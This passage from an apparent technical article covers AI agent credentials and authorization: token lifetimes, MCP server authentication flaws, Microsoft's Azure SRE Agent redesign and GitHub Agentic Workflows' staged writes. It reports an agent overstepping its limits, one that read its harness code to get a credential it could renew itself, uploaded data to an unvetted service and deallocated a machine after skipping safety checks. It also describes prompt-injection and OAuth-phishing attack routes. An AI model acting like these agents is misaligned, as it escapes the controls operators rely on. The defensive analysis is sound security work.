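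The harm from a stolen token usually depends on whether the thief has time to finish the attack before the token expires. If a token with lifetime L is stolen at a random moment, an attack of length d, shorter than L, can finish in time with probability 1 − d/L. A three-minute attack, like the copying of Cloudflare's support cases, would succeed in 95% of thefts of a one-hour token. A two-hour attack would never finish in time with a one-hour token, but almost always would with a 90-day token. Short lifetimes therefore stop slow attacks but have little effect on fast ones by thieves who know what they want.

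Thefts are not spread evenly over a token's life. A thief who finds a token in an old configuration file probably finds it long after a one-hour token would have expired, so the gain from shorter lifetimes is larger than the formula gives. But replacing one 90-day token with hourly tokens means issuing 2,160 of them. If a faulty program writes each new token to a log that an intruder can read continuously, the intruder always has a valid token and the gain disappears.

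Automatic refresh can also cancel the gain, because a thief who takes the refresh token too can keep renewing access for as long as the grant lasts. MCP therefore requires authorization servers to replace the refresh token on each use for clients that cannot keep a secret, such as desktop programs. If the thief and the real client both present the same refresh token, the server can detect the second use and cancel the grant. But an agent that has finished its job may never present its refresh token again, so a thief could go on renewing access unnoticed.

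An attacker who can steer the agent with injected text does not need to steal its token. The harness renews the token whenever it expires, so an agent that reads a malicious document in the sixth hour has the same authority it had in the first minute. Expiry limits such an agent only if renewal depends on a check that can fail, such as whether the task is still open.

A token with a broad scope is dangerous even if it expires quickly. NIST's article warns that moving to modern authorization protocols does not by itself prevent overly broad access. Under MCP's rules, for example, if the server does not name the scope it needs, the client requests every scope on the server's published list. The list is meant to contain only the minimum for basic use, but if a developer lists every scope, the client will request them all.

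Finally, expiry cannot stop an agent from doing harm while its token is valid, for example by making a call similar to the deletion at PocketOS.

### Authentication on live MCP servers

Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers*, measured how widely developers use these mechanisms. They searched two catalogues of internet-connected machines for signs of MCP and found 28,715 candidate addresses. They sent each address the message that opens an MCP session, and 7,973 servers gave a valid reply. Two researchers checked 100 of these by hand and found one false match.

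Of the 7,973 servers, 3,233 (40.55%) exposed their tools without authentication, 2,312 (29%) used a fixed token or API key, and 2,428 (30.45%) used OAuth. Fewer than a third therefore supported the kind of grant that Maria gave.

Most of the open servers that the team picked at random to examine were tests or demonstrations with no apparent sensitive data. One, however, was a customer-records system that a company had intended for internal use. Anyone could query more than 5,000 records containing names, phone numbers and addresses.

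In August, *Exposed by Design* (2026) reported that 380 of 414 audited servers (91.8%) lacked OAuth, compared with about 70% in the earlier study. The two samples differ, so the figures do not establish a trend. In a larger pool of 640 servers, *Exposed by Design* counted 687 tools that offered operating-system command execution to anyone who connected. Some servers with fixed tokens were hardly safer, because the tokens were predictable or empty.

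Zhou and colleagues then tested 119 of the OAuth servers and found at least one flaw in every one, 325 in total. The most common flaw, on 114 servers, was that anyone could automatically register a new client and have the one-time code sent to any address they chose. An attacker can register their own address and send a user the resulting sign-in link. If the user signs in and consents, the code goes to the attacker, who exchanges it for a valid token. PKCE does not prevent this, because the attacker started the process and made the secret. Expiry does not help much either, because the attacker receives the token as soon as it is issued, can use it for all of L, and may receive a refresh token as well.

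Other flaws made such attacks easier. On 72 servers, the consent page did not show where the code would go, and 81 servers accepted requests that omitted or weakened PKCE. Six accepted a one-time code more than once.

The team chose the 119 servers from the 2,428 that used OAuth. It kept only those that advertised automatic registration, because registering by hand on each of the others would have taken too long. It then removed duplicates, servers that failed to connect and those behind strict company controls. This selection favours the servers most prone to the most common flaw, so the result does not show that every OAuth server has a flaw. The flaws differ in severity. The team's reports led to nine entries in CVE, the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities.

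Zhou and colleagues attribute the flaws partly to haste. MCP had no authentication requirements when it appeared in November 2024, and its maintainers revised the authorization rules three times in 2025. Many developers seem to have implemented just enough of OAuth to make connections work. The July 2026 specification discourages automatic registration and keeps it only for compatibility with older systems.

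### What outlives a token

When a user's access token expires, the authorization server may still have a record of their consent. It can then issue the next token without showing the consent page again, unless someone withdraws the grant itself.

The agent may also remember what it read. If it stored the suppliers' bank details in its long-term memory, it can repeat them after it has lost access to the invoices. It may also have stored an instruction that an attacker hid in one of them. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agents that keep information between sessions, notes that such an instruction can take effect long after the attacker's session has ended. By then the agent may have a new token, issued for an unrelated job. A saved preference can accidentally have a similar effect, because it may silently fill in the details of a tool call long after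 the user has changed their mind.

Research has paid less attention to controlling this stored information than to using it. Ding and colleagues classified 435 works and found that 269 dealt with retrieving stored information, 72 with authority, meaning what permits a stored item to influence an action, and only 27 with rolling back its effects. None reported how often recovery succeeded after corruption or what resources it required. The survey presents these counts as estimates for the works it selected, not for the whole field. But most of its search rounds targeted governance and related topics, so the low counts probably don't result from searching too little for such work.

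Queued work is easy to overlook when revoking access. Under the transaction token draft, a service can start a scheduled job on a user's behalf without presenting any token from that user. It signs a statement of its identity and its request, and the transaction token service decides whether to accept it. A payment that Maria's agent scheduled for Friday could go ahead even if an administrator revoked her token on Wednesday, unless the service checks that her permission still stands.

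Expiry also does not undo completed changes, such as payments, and as Wei and Xiong point out, revoking read access does not recall information that an agent has already released. An administrator who ends a grant may therefore also have to cancel its queued jobs, clear what the agent stored and trace the changes the agent made. Tracing them is possible only if the system recorded which grant authorised each change.

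### When a standing permission makes sense

Some jobs gain little from expiring authority. An agent that labels incoming support requests every night, for example, needs the same permission each time, and anyone can correct a wrong label with a click. If the permission expired every evening, someone would have to renew it or the labels would be missing in the morning, and they would learn nothing new from the renewal request.

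Frequent approval requests can also make users less careful about the important ones. NIST's article compares this risk to an attack in which an intruder floods a user with sign-in prompts until the user accepts one. Users are more likely to read prompts that appear only for unusual or irreversible actions.

A developer can avoid the prompts by letting software renew a short-lived token automatically. This still protects against misuse of old copies of the access token, but if nothing checks the renewals, the agent itself has a standing permission.

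A standing permission is easiest to justify when its scope is narrow, its owner can revoke it, and someone can easily undo anything the agent does with it. The PocketOS token might have been justifiable if it had permitted only changes to web addresses. Permission to read is harder to judge because, although reading changes nothing in the system, nobody can take back a confidential record once the agent has disclosed it. Standing access to customer files therefore needs a stronger justification than standing permission to label support requests.

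## Azure SRE Agent: credentials valid for a single call

The tools in Microsoft's Azure SRE Agent get credentials that expire after one call. The agent diagnoses and repairs services that run in Azure, Microsoft's cloud. SRE stands for site reliability engineering, the work of keeping online services running. When the agent went on general sale in March 2026, Microsoft reported that its own teams had deployed more than 1,300 instances.

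*Execute Mitigations*, a page of Microsoft's product documentation, gives an example in which the agent responds to an alert that a web service is short of memory. The agent reads the service's measurements, finds no recent code changes, and finds that a restart fixed the problem last time. It proposes another restart, someone approves it, and the agent confirms that memory use has fallen from 94% to 42%. The agent can run almost any command in Azure's command-line tool if its account has permission.

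In *Stop restricting the agent. Start restricting its environment*, Microsoft engineers Mehta and Agarwal (2026) describe four mistakes that led the company to rebuild Azure SRE Agent.

### Four mistakes

The first mistake began in an early test, when the agent's short-lived token expired while it was preparing a code change for GitHub. The harness should have fetched a new one. Instead, the agent read the harness's source code, worked out how the harness signed in, and asked a researcher to complete a login. It then saved the new access and refresh tokens to its own disk for later use. The original token had expired as intended, but the agent now had a credential it could renew by itself. The agent at PocketOS had also looked for a token after a problem with its login details.

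In the second case, an alert contained a screenshot and the agent had no tool for reading images. It found a free text-recognition service on the internet, uploaded the screenshot and read the text it returned. The screenshot was only a test image, but the agent could have sent a customer's data to the same unvetted company. Its prompt prohibited this, but the network did not block the upload.

In the third case, a customer had left a credential in a code repository. The agent found it while investigating a problem, repeated it in its report and saved it to long-term memory with a warning never to use it. The warning was sensible, but the secret was now in two more places where nobody replacing leaked credentials would think to look.

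The fourth mistake changed a running system. The agent's instructions allowed it to deallocate virtual machines (shut them down and release their hardware) only after completing five safety checks. Once, it had completed three checks when the logging service stopped working. The agent recalled an earlier case when deallocation had been safe, and deallocated the machine anyway.

No attacker was involved in any of these cases. Mehta and Agarwal point out that an attacker who plants text in a log could produce the same commands, and that the machine executing them cannot distinguish an attacker's suggestion from the model's own idea. They conclude that an agent will eventually do whatever its environment permits, so those permissions are the real policy.

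### Moving the controls out of reach

In the original design, the harness, the tools, the credentials and any code the model wrote shared one machine. Microsoft had taken this arrangement from coding assistants, where a developer is usually watching. The agent could read the harness's files, and the model's code could use the machine's network connection and identity. Adding more checks to the harness would not have solved the problem, because the agent could have edited them or shut them down. The design therefore failed Anderson's requirement that the enforcing mechanism be tamperproof.

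Microsoft now runs the harness in a trusted runtime and the model's commands and code in a separate microVM, a small virtual machine with its own kernel (the core of an operating system). The two communicate only through a narrow set of structured requests. The agent can open any file and start any program inside the microVM, but it cannot access the software that sets up its tools, applies policy or fetches credentials, because that software is not on the microVM's disk.

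Some tools still run on the trusted side. According to Microsoft's *Network Requirements*, the microVM handles terminal commands, the model's code and local MCP servers, while the runtime handles the built-in Azure tools and connections to remote MCP servers. Microsoft wrote the built-in tools, so they are less likely than the model's code to attack the harness. But a misled agent can call them too, and a customer who routes the microVM's traffic through a company firewall will not see those calls at the firewall.

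Mehta and Agarwal write that the screenshot upload would now fail, because a boundary outside the microVM blocks outbound traffic unless someone has allowed the destination. However, according to Microsoft's *Azure SRE Agent network integration (preview)*, a product documentation page from June 2026, the agent could by default reach any address on the internet. Microsoft warned that this allows sensitive data to leak and exposes the agent to hostile text.

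Microsoft's *Network Controls* describes three modes. Unrestricted, which permits every destination, was still the default as of October, and Microsoft's *Frequently Asked Questions* also lists it as the default. Limited permits only addresses that an administrator has listed. Azure VNet sends most traffic through the customer's own private network and firewall. It left preview in August, according to Microsoft's *Try Azure SRE Agent with no always-on charges* (2026).

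A customer who keeps the default settings therefore seems to get an agent that could repeat the screenshot upload. The documentation is not entirely consistent, since two security pages, including Microsoft's *Security Overview*, describe the sandbox as limited to known service domains. The network pages are probably more reliable because they describe the modes in detail and agree with each other. Mehta and Agarwal may be describing how Microsoft configures its own agents. The platform that supplies the microVMs, Microsoft's *Azure Container Apps Sandboxes*, lets customers configure rules for refusing outbound traffic.

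In Azure VNet mode, traffic from connectors, which link the agent to outside services, still travels over the public internet. Administrators can also let traffic to code repositories, package registries and remote MCP servers bypass the private network. Microsoft offers these exceptions as a temporary measure for customers whose firewalls can filter only by IP address, because services such as GitHub change their addresses often.

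### One code push

The agent's code runs isolated in a microVM, but the tools inside it still have to sign in to other services. If Microsoft put a token in the microVM, every script and downloaded package there could read it. Limiting the network to approved addresses would not prevent theft, because an agent that needs GitHub for its work can also reach an attacker's repository on GitHub.

Microsoft lets the sandbox use credentials without holding them. Suppose the agent has traced an outage to a wrong setting in a customer's repository and saved a correction on a separate branch, a parallel version of the code. It runs `git push` to upload the branch. Git runs its usual credential lookup but receives an opaque handle, a string that works only at Microsoft's outbound proxy. Git then includes the handle in the request it sends towards GitHub.

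The proxy intercepts the request and checks the handle against four conditions. The push for which the handle was issued must still be in progress. The request must go to the repository approved for that call, so a handle for one repository fails at another, even within the same organisation. The operation must also be the approved one, in this case pushing one branch, so the handle can't be used to change the repository's settings. Finally, the handle must not have been used before.

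If the request passes, the proxy replaces the handle with a real, short-lived credential and forwards the request to GitHub. The handle then stops working. The real credential never enters the microVM's files or memory and never appears in the tool's output, so the model cannot read or save it. Git and the other tools need no changes because they request credentials as usual.

A malicious package that copied the handle would gain very little. The handle would be useless to the package's author, and the proxy would refuse a second use if the package waited until the push had finished. By contrast, the one-hour tokens that many services issue would usually give a thief enough time for a quick attack like the copying of Cloudflare's support cases.

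The contents of the push are harder to control. The proxy's four conditions cover where a request goes and what kind of operation it is, so an agent that has followed an injected instruction could still push harmful code to the approved branch. Other code in the microVM might do the same, because files there persist between calls in the same conversation and a malicious script could alter the correction, or git itself, before the next push.

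Mehta and Agarwal argue that the handles also prevent a repeat of the first mistake, because Microsoft now issues and renews credentials outside the microVM. The agent can no longer read the harness's sign-in code. But GitHub publishes its sign-in procedure, so a capable model could probably write the code itself and again ask someone to log in. To prevent that, the proxy would have to block GitHub's sign-in address, or the person would have to refuse.

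### What lasts longer than a call

The single-use rule applies to the credentials a tool can use, but there are still longer-lived credentials behind them. The table lists lifetimes from Microsoft's security documentation and one from Microsoft's *Agent Permissions*.

| Credential | How long it lasts | Renewal |
|---|---|---|
| Action token for a tool call | One use | A new one for each call |
| Token for the agent's own Azure account | About an hour | Automatic |
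| OAuth token for a code-hosting service | Depends on the service | 20 minutes before expiry |
| Token for the agent's file storage | One hour | 15 minutes before expiry |
| Administrator's token, lent to the agent | Up to one investigation task | Another grant from an administrator |

The agent's own Azure account, which Microsoft calls a managed identity, keeps its permissions until someone removes them. A separate identity service holds the account's tokens and renews them without human approval. The agent therefore has standing authority in Azure even though no tool in the sandbox holds a standing credential. Single-use handles make this authority hard to steal, but they do not limit how long a misled agent can use it.

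The last row of the table applies when the agent's account lacks a permission it needs. An administrator can then let the agent repeat the command with the administrator's own access. Microsoft encrypts the administrator's token and stores it with the record of the approval. In a long investigation, the agent reuses the token for every operation until the task ends, so an administrator who thinks they are approving one command may be approving more.

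Microsoft's description of its design leaves some doubt about its claim that credential theft is "structurally impossible". Microsoft first says that the identity service issues a short-lived token to the tool's process, but later on the same page says that the proxy attaches the token and tool code never handles it. The second version matches Mehta and Agarwal's account. If the first is accurate for some tools, malicious code inside those tools could read a real token.

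The design also depends on services outside the sandbox, as a since-patched gateway flaw showed in April 2026. Microsoft's *Azure SRE Agent Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026) records the flaw as improper authentication. SecurityV0, a security firm, reports that anyone with a free account on Microsoft's sign-in service could watch another customer's live sessions, including credentials in command output.

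### Secrets that arrive as data

Handles protect the credentials the agent uses, but not those it finds in what it reads. A command may return a password in its normal output, and logs and configuration files often contain credentials. The third mistake happened this way. Once the model had read the customer's secret, the secret could spread to its notes, its memory and any other agents it started.

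Microsoft is internally testing a filter that removes sensitive values from a tool's output before the model reads it. Such a filter can remove only what it recognises. Cloud service keys tend to follow fixed formats, but a password made from two ordinary words looks like any other text.

Azure SRE Agent already blocks every command for Azure Key Vault, the service where customers are supposed to keep their secrets. This closes off the most obvious source, but the agent can still read secrets carelessly stored elsewhere. Those secrets may remain in the conversation history for a long time, because Microsoft keeps excerpts of tool results there until someone deletes the conversation.

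### A valid credential and a wrong action

None of these measures would have stopped the agent from deallocating the virtual machine, because it had permission to do so and used a legitimate route. A handle for that one operation on that one machine would have met all four of the proxy's conditions. The agent's error was acting without the evidence that the five checks should have provided.

The approval policy did not catch the action either, because the agent took a path that the policy did not cover. Under Microsoft's current rule, as Mehta and Agarwal describe it, the agent may read without asking, a person must approve every change, and the system blocks deletions. Deallocating a machine is a change, so this rule would have required a person's approval, provided that it covered every path.

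However, the rule treats all changes alike. An engineer must approve restarting a disposable test machine just as they must approve restarting a database that customers depend on. Mehta and Agarwal object that a person who approves every step is still operating the system "one click at a time". They are therefore building a guard that runs outside the agent's reasoning and scores each proposed action on the operation, its target and the evidence for it. A restart of a test machine that several sources show to be unresponsive would go ahead. An action on a critical system would wait for a person, as would any action whose evidence was missing or out of date. The fourth mistake would have failed the evidence check.

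They call this the least settled part of their design, and the evidence is probably the hardest part to get right. If the guard relies on the agent's summary of the five checks, it will accept an incorrect report that they are complete. If the guard gathers the evidence itself, it needs access to the same logs and some way to interpret them. They also prefer deterministic rules to a model's judgement, but such rules may be difficult to use for scoring whether a host is really broken.

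For the virtual machine, a simpler fix would have worked: an ordinary program that runs the five checks and refuses the deallocation unless all five succeed. Somebody had already written the checks down, so this required no judgement. The guard would be more useful for the many actions that have no written checks.

Customers can build a program like this with a hook, a script that runs before a tool call and can block it. But Microsoft's *Agent Hooks* explains that if the script crashes or times out, the default setting lets the call proceed. A script that queries an unavailable logging service could easily crash, and the agent might then deallocate the machine as it did before. Microsoft recommends changing the setting for security checks so that a failed script blocks the call.

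### Approval by default

According to Microsoft's *Run Modes*, a new agent starts in Review mode, where it proposes changes and an administrator approves or denies them. But incident response plans and scheduled tasks, which are the jobs most likely to run unwatched, start in Autonomous mode, where the agent acts at once and reports afterwards.

The agent's default permissions limit the danger because its account can read resources but not change them. To restart a server, an autonomous agent would have to request temporary access from an administrator. But if a customer chooses the "Privileged" level when creating the agent, an autonomous plan can change live systems without asking. Whether writes wait for approval therefore depends on both the permission level and the autonomy setting, and a customer who relaxes the first may not realise that the second is already relaxed.

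Review mode requires approval only for operations on Azure infrastructure, such as restarting a service. Unless the customer adds a separate rule, the agent can send an email or post to a chat channel without approval. Either action could disclose a secret.

Microsoft advises customers to begin in Review mode, watch the agent's proposals for two to four weeks, and switch to Autonomous mode for the kinds of incident where they always approve. This is a reasonable way to reduce the number of approval requests, but it relies on past cases, much as the agent did when it deallocated the machine. A month of approvals shows that a restart is usually right for a certain alert, but someone still reviewing each proposal might notice the one night when a check was missing.

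The block on deletions applies in both modes, but it works by checking the command's text. In its hooks documentation, Microsoft warns that its sample list of forbidden commands is "not a security boundary", because the same command can take many forms and another tool may have the same effect. Mehta and Agarwal report that they recently closed a gap that let the agent take a blocked action through a different tool. A customer gets firmer protection by giving the agent's account a role that does not permit deletion, because Azure itself then checks every request, whichever tool sent it.

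### Sharing an agent between people

The confused deputy problem arises again because a whole team can use the same agent. An engineer who isn't allowed to restart the payment service could ask the agent to do it. The engineer could also teach the agent a procedure that it stores in shared memory and follows weeks later, when an administrator is using it.

Under Mehta and Agarwal's rule, the environment may narrow a caller's authority but the agent must never widen it. The system therefore applies the caller's role before the model starts reasoning. The role determines which tools the harness offers, which memory the agent can read or change, where the sandbox can connect, and which credentials the proxy may add. In their account, readers can only observe, users can chat without changing shared behaviour, operators can manage shared settings, and administrators can approve or delegate powerful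 actions.

Microsoft's *User Roles and Permissions* describes similar roles. A Standard User can chat and request actions, an Author can build specialised agents but cannot chat, and only an Administrator can approve actions. Microsoft's servers enforce these limits, so a user who clicks a button that the website should have hidden gets an error.

Other parts of the documentation are harder to reconcile with the rule. According to Microsoft's *Tool Access Policies*, any user may add a rule that allows a tool within one conversation. The tool then runs immediately, even in Review mode, unless an administrator has denied it for everyone. So a Standard User, who cannot approve a restart, can apparently add a rule that lets the restart run without approval.

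Standard Users can also upload documents to the agent's shared knowledge base and edit scheduled tasks, although Mehta and Agarwal say ordinary users cannot change shared behaviour. When a Standard User creates a task through the agent's programming interface, Microsoft prevents them from giving it more autonomy than the agent's general setting allows, but it does not repeat this check when someone edits the task. If an administrator has set a task to run autonomously, a Standard User could seemingly rewrite its instructions and leave that setting in place.

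Connectors can reintroduce standing credentials. To connect the agent to Atlassian's project-tracking and documentation tools, a guide in Microsoft's *azure sre agent* blog collection recommends a personal API token and links to a page that preselects every available permission. The agent then acts in those tools with the token creator's access, regardless of who is asking. The connectors for Amazon's and Google's clouds, which Microsoft introduced in November 2026, avoid this kind of stored key because those clouds accept the agent's Azure identity directly and apply their own limits to it.

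In November, Microsoft also previewed a smaller version of the agent that follows the narrowing rule more closely. A developer opens it from the page of a malfunctioning application, and it uses that developer's own Azure identity, so it can see only what the developer is allowed to see. It asks before reading anything, and Microsoft deletes its sandbox when the session ends. It doesn't need its own account, partly because it only proposes repairs, which the developer has to carry out.

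## GitHub Agentic Workflows: writes staged and checked before they happen

The smaller Azure agent proposes repairs and leaves the developer to carry them out. GitHub Agentic Workflows also separates proposing a change from making it, but ordinary software makes the change, usually with nobody watching. While the agent runs, it can read the project but not alter it. It records its proposed changes, and after it exits, separate jobs check them and carry out the ones that pass. GitHub's *Under the hood* calls the mechanism "safe outputs" and the principle behind it "stage and vet all writes". It is a form of policy-brokered write access in which the broker acts only after the agent has finished.

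### An unattended agent in a public project

GitHub Actions, GitHub's automation service, runs jobs on a schedule or when something happens in a repository. For example, it can test the code each time someone changes it. Agentic Workflows lets these jobs run a coding agent such as Copilot, Claude or Codex. A maintainer (someone who looks after the project) describes the task in a text file with the permissions at the top, and a compiler turns the file into an ordinary Actions workflow.

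An attacker needs no special access to reach such an agent. The agent often reads issues, which are the reports and requests people post on a project's page, and almost anyone can post one on a public project.

By default, everything in a GitHub Actions workflow shares the same access. GitHub explains that an agent with this access could read secrets in configuration files, interfere with other tools and contact any machine on the internet. Its engineers therefore assume that the agent will try to do things it shouldn't, including through channels it is allowed to use. They run the agent in a container behind a firewall and keep secrets outside the container, much as Microsoft does. But an agent with no secrets could still flood a project with pointless issues, so they also control its writes.

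### From an issue to a pull request

Suppose the maintainers of a calendar library have an agent that runs whenever anyone opens an issue. A stranger opens one to report that the installation guide gives an outdated command.

Before the agent sees the issue, a preparatory step disables embedded web code, removes links to untrusted sites and cuts off very long posts, according to GitHub's *Security Architecture*. An injected instruction in plain English would pass through unchanged.

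The agent's job then starts with a read-only token. The agent reads the issue, finds the guide and corrects the command in its own copy of the files. Next it calls the `create_pull_request` tool with a title and a description. A pull request is a proposed change that others can review before a maintainer merges it into the project. The tool belongs to an MCP server, which checks the fields, adds the request to a file as one line of structured data, and returns "success" before anything has changed on GitHub.

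When the agent exits, Actions stores the file together with the patch, a record of the edits to the guide. A threat-detection job examines both. If its verdict allows the request to proceed, another job, which has write permission, downloads and processes the file.

GitHub's *Safe Outputs MCP Gateway Specification* (2026), a working draft last revised in October, fixes the order of this job's checks. The job checks the format of each request, counts the requests of each type, cleans their text and filters their links. It then checks which repository each request would change and resolves references to other items. It may contact GitHub's API only after completing these steps. In the example, it creates a branch with the corrected guide and opens the pull request, as a draft by default. It also adds a footer that links to the run, so the maintainers can see where the change came from.

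### A limit of three pull requests

A maintainer could set the agent's permissions like this:

```yaml
permissions:
  contents: read
  issues: read
safe-outputs:
  create-pull-request:
    max: 3
  add-comment:
```

The first three lines let the agent read the code and the issues. The rest let it request up to three pull requests and one comment, the default limit for comments. Other defaults restrict the size of a change. For example, one pull request may alter at most 100 files, according to GitHub's *Safe Outputs (Pull Requests)*.

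GitHub's specification requires the write job to reject all four pull requests if the agent requests a fourth. The stated reason is that carrying out part of a batch could leave the project in an inconsistent state. But an attacker who can provoke one extra request can block three good ones.

The software may not always have followed this rule. The *Daily Agentic Workflow Audit* (2026), a report on the project's own runs, describes a June run in which the agent requested three issues against a limit of one and received two errors. This suggests that the software refused only the excess requests, though the agent cannot exceed its quota either way.

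Suppose the agent reads injected instructions to close every open issue. The configuration does not declare that operation, so the compiler creates no tool for it. If a maintainer disables an operation by setting its limit to zero, the server must answer any call to it with "Method not found", and a call to an undeclared tool should fail the same way. An agent with a command line might instead write the request directly into the file. The specification therefore requires the write job to enforce the limits again, regardless of what the server did.

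In the third case, a permitted comment contains a link to a fake download page. The write job removes the link and posts the rest. According to GitHub's *Safe Outputs*, the job by default allows only links to GitHub's own domains and replaces others with "(redacted)". The specification, however, describes no filtering until the maintainer lists some domains. *Safe Outputs* is probably right, since *Security Architecture* agrees with it, but a maintainer can avoid relying on the default by listing the allowed domains. Under either description, a link to a malicious repository on GitHub would pass.

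The cleaning step also disables mentions of people who have no connection to the project or the issue, so the agent cannot send them notifications. It does the same to a command such as `/close` at the start of a comment, because another bot might obey it. The job posts the comment on the issue that started the run, even if the agent supplies a different issue number, unless the maintainer has let the agent choose the issue.

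### Fixed rules and a model's verdict

Only one of the checks relies on a language model by default.

| Check | What it covers | Method |
|---|---|---|
| Available operations | Whether the maintainer declared the operation | Fixed rules |
| Format | Required fields and their types | Fixed rules |
| Quota | Number of requests of each type in one run | Fixed rules |
| Content cleaning | Links, mentions, commands and hidden text | Fixed rules |
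| Target | The repository or issue that would change | Fixed rules |
| Threat detection | Prompt injection, leaked secrets, malicious code | Language model, with optional scanners |

Injected text cannot create an exception to the fixed rules. But these rules do not cover what a change means, so threat detection checks that.

GitHub's *Threat Detection* describes how the detector works. By default, it uses the same AI engine as the agent, but with instructions to look for threats. It receives the original task, the agent's requests and the patch, then gives a yes-or-no answer, with reasons, on each of the three threats in the table. Maintainers can add ordinary scanners that look for known kinds of secret or common programming errors, and can turn off the model and use only the scanners.

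GitHub gives no figures there for missed attacks or false alarms. The detector reads text that an attacker may have influenced, so wording that misled the agent might also mislead the detector. But the detector cannot write to the project or relax the other checks, so an attacker who fools it is still limited by the quota and the list of permitted operations.

The settings determine what happens after a threat verdict. *Threat Detection* and *Security Architecture* describe a block, in which the workflow fails and writes nothing. *Threat Detection* adds that the workflow stops if the detector breaks down. GitHub's specification describes a warn mode, in which a flagged issue, comment or pull request still appears but carries a prominent caution. In this mode, if the agent asked to add code to an existing pull request, the write job opens a new one for review instead, and it refuses flagged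 merges, closures and label changes.

According to *gh aw threat detection*, the detector's documentation, one setting selects warn mode for any value other than "false", so a maintainer who expects a block should check it. A warning may alert people to a suspicious patch, but it comes too late for a password leaked in a public comment.

### When an attacker controls the agent

An attacker who controls everything the agent does, including the code in its container, can put anything in the request file. But GitHub states that even a fully compromised agent cannot directly modify the repository. The agent's token is read-only, and the write credential belongs to a job that starts after the agent has exited. That job checks the file as data and does not run it.

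The design meets the first two of Anderson's 1972 requirements fairly well. The agent cannot alter the checks, because they run in another job, and it cannot bypass them, because it has no credential for writing to the repository. The third, that the mechanism be small enough to test completely, is harder to meet. GitHub's specification lists 45 types of operation, many with their own settings, and GitHub revised it eight times in September 2026.

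Some recent revisions closed gaps in the checks. In August, GitHub removed an option that let the agent choose which existing comment to overwrite. It then restored the option only for comments listed by a trusted part of the workflow. In September, GitHub specified that when the agent adds or removes labels, the write job must ignore the agent's choice of issue unless the maintainer has allowed the agent to choose.

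The separation between recording requests and writing to GitHub seems less complete for code changes than for comments, which need no shared folder. In the specification's diagram, the server that records requests has no access to GitHub's API. But a threat added in September involves the same server holding a GitHub token and running git in a folder that the agent can write to. An agent could plant settings there that make the server match a folder to the wrong repository. GitHub now requires the server to consult the compiler's own list of folders first, and to check the target against the permitted repositories before sending any code.

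The write job's token also permits more than the agent may request. To open a pull request, the job has to create a branch, which requires permission to write to the repository's contents, and that permission also covers other code changes. The job's program limits the job to the declared operation, so a bug in that program could cause a write the maintainer never allowed.

Finally, the guarantee covers the repository but not every system a workflow can reach. In its permissions guide, GitHub describes a permission that lets a workflow request short-lived tokens for outside clouds, such as Amazon's, and does not require safe outputs. If an agent could use such a token, it might change a company's servers during the run. Only the cloud's permissions and the firewall would then limit the damage.

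### Permitted writes that mislead

GitHub acknowledges that an agent acting within its limits may still produce content that looks legitimate but is inappropriate. In the calendar project, the stranger's "corrected" command might install a package whose name differs by one letter from the real one. The agent's patch would change only one line of the guide. If the detector missed the change and a maintainer merged it after a quick look, readers who ran the command would install the attacker's package.

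A person can catch this before it takes effect because the change arrives as a pull request. But a comment becomes public as soon as the write job posts it, and a maintainer can configure the system to merge pull requests automatically, so a staged write may take effect without anyone reviewing it. For stronger control, maintainers can keep the write credentials in a protected environment, which makes the write job wait until a designated reviewer approves it.

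GitHub also offers a "staged mode", which only previews the agent's writes and never carries them out. A maintainer can use it to watch a new agent for a while before letting it change the project.

Quotas limit bad writes only within each run. If every new issue starts the agent, a stranger who opens twenty issues could cause sixty pull requests under a limit of three per run. GitHub's *Example*, a guide to automated maintenance, also recommends capping the number of runs. A cap of five runs in a given period would allow at most fifteen pull requests. The guide advises maintainers to match this number to the time they have for reviews. It reports that those who found the default pace too fast ran their agents less often instead of turning them off.

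A permitted comment could also reveal the contents of a private repository. By default, GitHub restricts the flow of private data into public places, although a maintainer can opt out unless the compiler is in strict mode. The system also hides secrets that the maintainer has registered and searches for text that looks like a credential. GitHub rates this search as only moderately effective because it can miss credentials in unfamiliar formats.

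Most public evidence of how the system performs comes from the project itself. The *Daily Agentic Workflow Audit* reports that 89.4% of runs in one afternoon succeeded and five failed, each in a different way. Three of the failures came from infrastructure, experiments or other causes outside the agent. These figures describe reliability on an ordinary day and do not measure how well the checks resist an attack.

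### The cost of waiting

The main drawback of this design is that the agent cannot see the results of its writes. GitHub has reduced the problem for simple sequences. To open an issue and mention it in a comment, the agent can give the issue a temporary name, which the write job later replaces with the real number. It can also make one request depend on another, so that the comment appears only if the job has created the issue. But if a later write fails, the job does not undo the earlier ones.

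A temporary name does not help when the agent's next step depends on the result of an earlier write. Suppose the agent should open a pull request, wait for the project's tests and repair the code if they fail. It can run many tests on its own copy, but some may need systems that its container cannot reach. The agent has exited by the time those tests run on the pull request, so the maintainer has to build a second workflow that takes the pull request's number from the first and starts a new agent. Azure SRE Agent's example repair, in which the agent restarted a service and then checked its memory use, would also take two runs under this design. A policy engine that decides on each call during the run would not delay writes until the agent exits.

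Splitting the work can set off a chain of workflows, because an agent can ask to start others, up to three by default, and each of those might start more. GitHub's *Rate Limiting Controls* says the default limits on risky operations are meant to prevent exponential growth.

The second agent also has no record of the first agent's work unless the workflow saves notes, and an attacker could try to plant instructions in them. GitHub therefore sorts one kind of saved memory into four levels of trust. The highest is for runs restricted to code that maintainers have reviewed and merged, and the lowest is for runs with no such restriction. An agent can read notes only from its own level or higher, so an agent that reads strangers' issues cannot leave instructions for one that handles only reviewed code.

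Delayed checks can also make the agent's account of its work unreliable. The reply "success" means only that the server has recorded the request. The server immediately refuses a comment that is too long or contains too many links, so the agent can correct it. But the specification's write job counts requests after the run, so an agent may report that it has opened four pull requests shortly before the job rejects them all. Because labels and comments have separate quotas, an agent allowed ten labels and one comment could also label nine pull requests as ready, and the job would then refuse all nine comments explaining why.

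The project may change while a request waits. If somebody fixed the guide before the agent's pull request appeared, the maintainers would have to notice the duplicate. For code reviews, GitHub records which version the agent read and attaches the review to that version, even if a newer one has arrived.

Because the write requests are stored, a maintainer with sufficient rights can replay them without running the agent again if the write job fails, for instance when GitHub's interface is temporarily unavailable. The maintainer can also replay requests that threat detection has blocked. A replay applies every request as if the original run had succeeded, so the maintainer should read them first.

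## Experiments with policy engines that check every tool call

A policy engine decides whether to allow each tool call while the agent is still running, unlike GitHub's write job. In experiments, these engines have stopped most prompt injection attacks but have often blocked legitimate work too. The results depend heavily on who or what writes the rules.

### One rule and three calls

A policy decision is a function with five inputs and three possible answers:

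`decide(caller, action, target, arguments, history) → allow, deny or ask`

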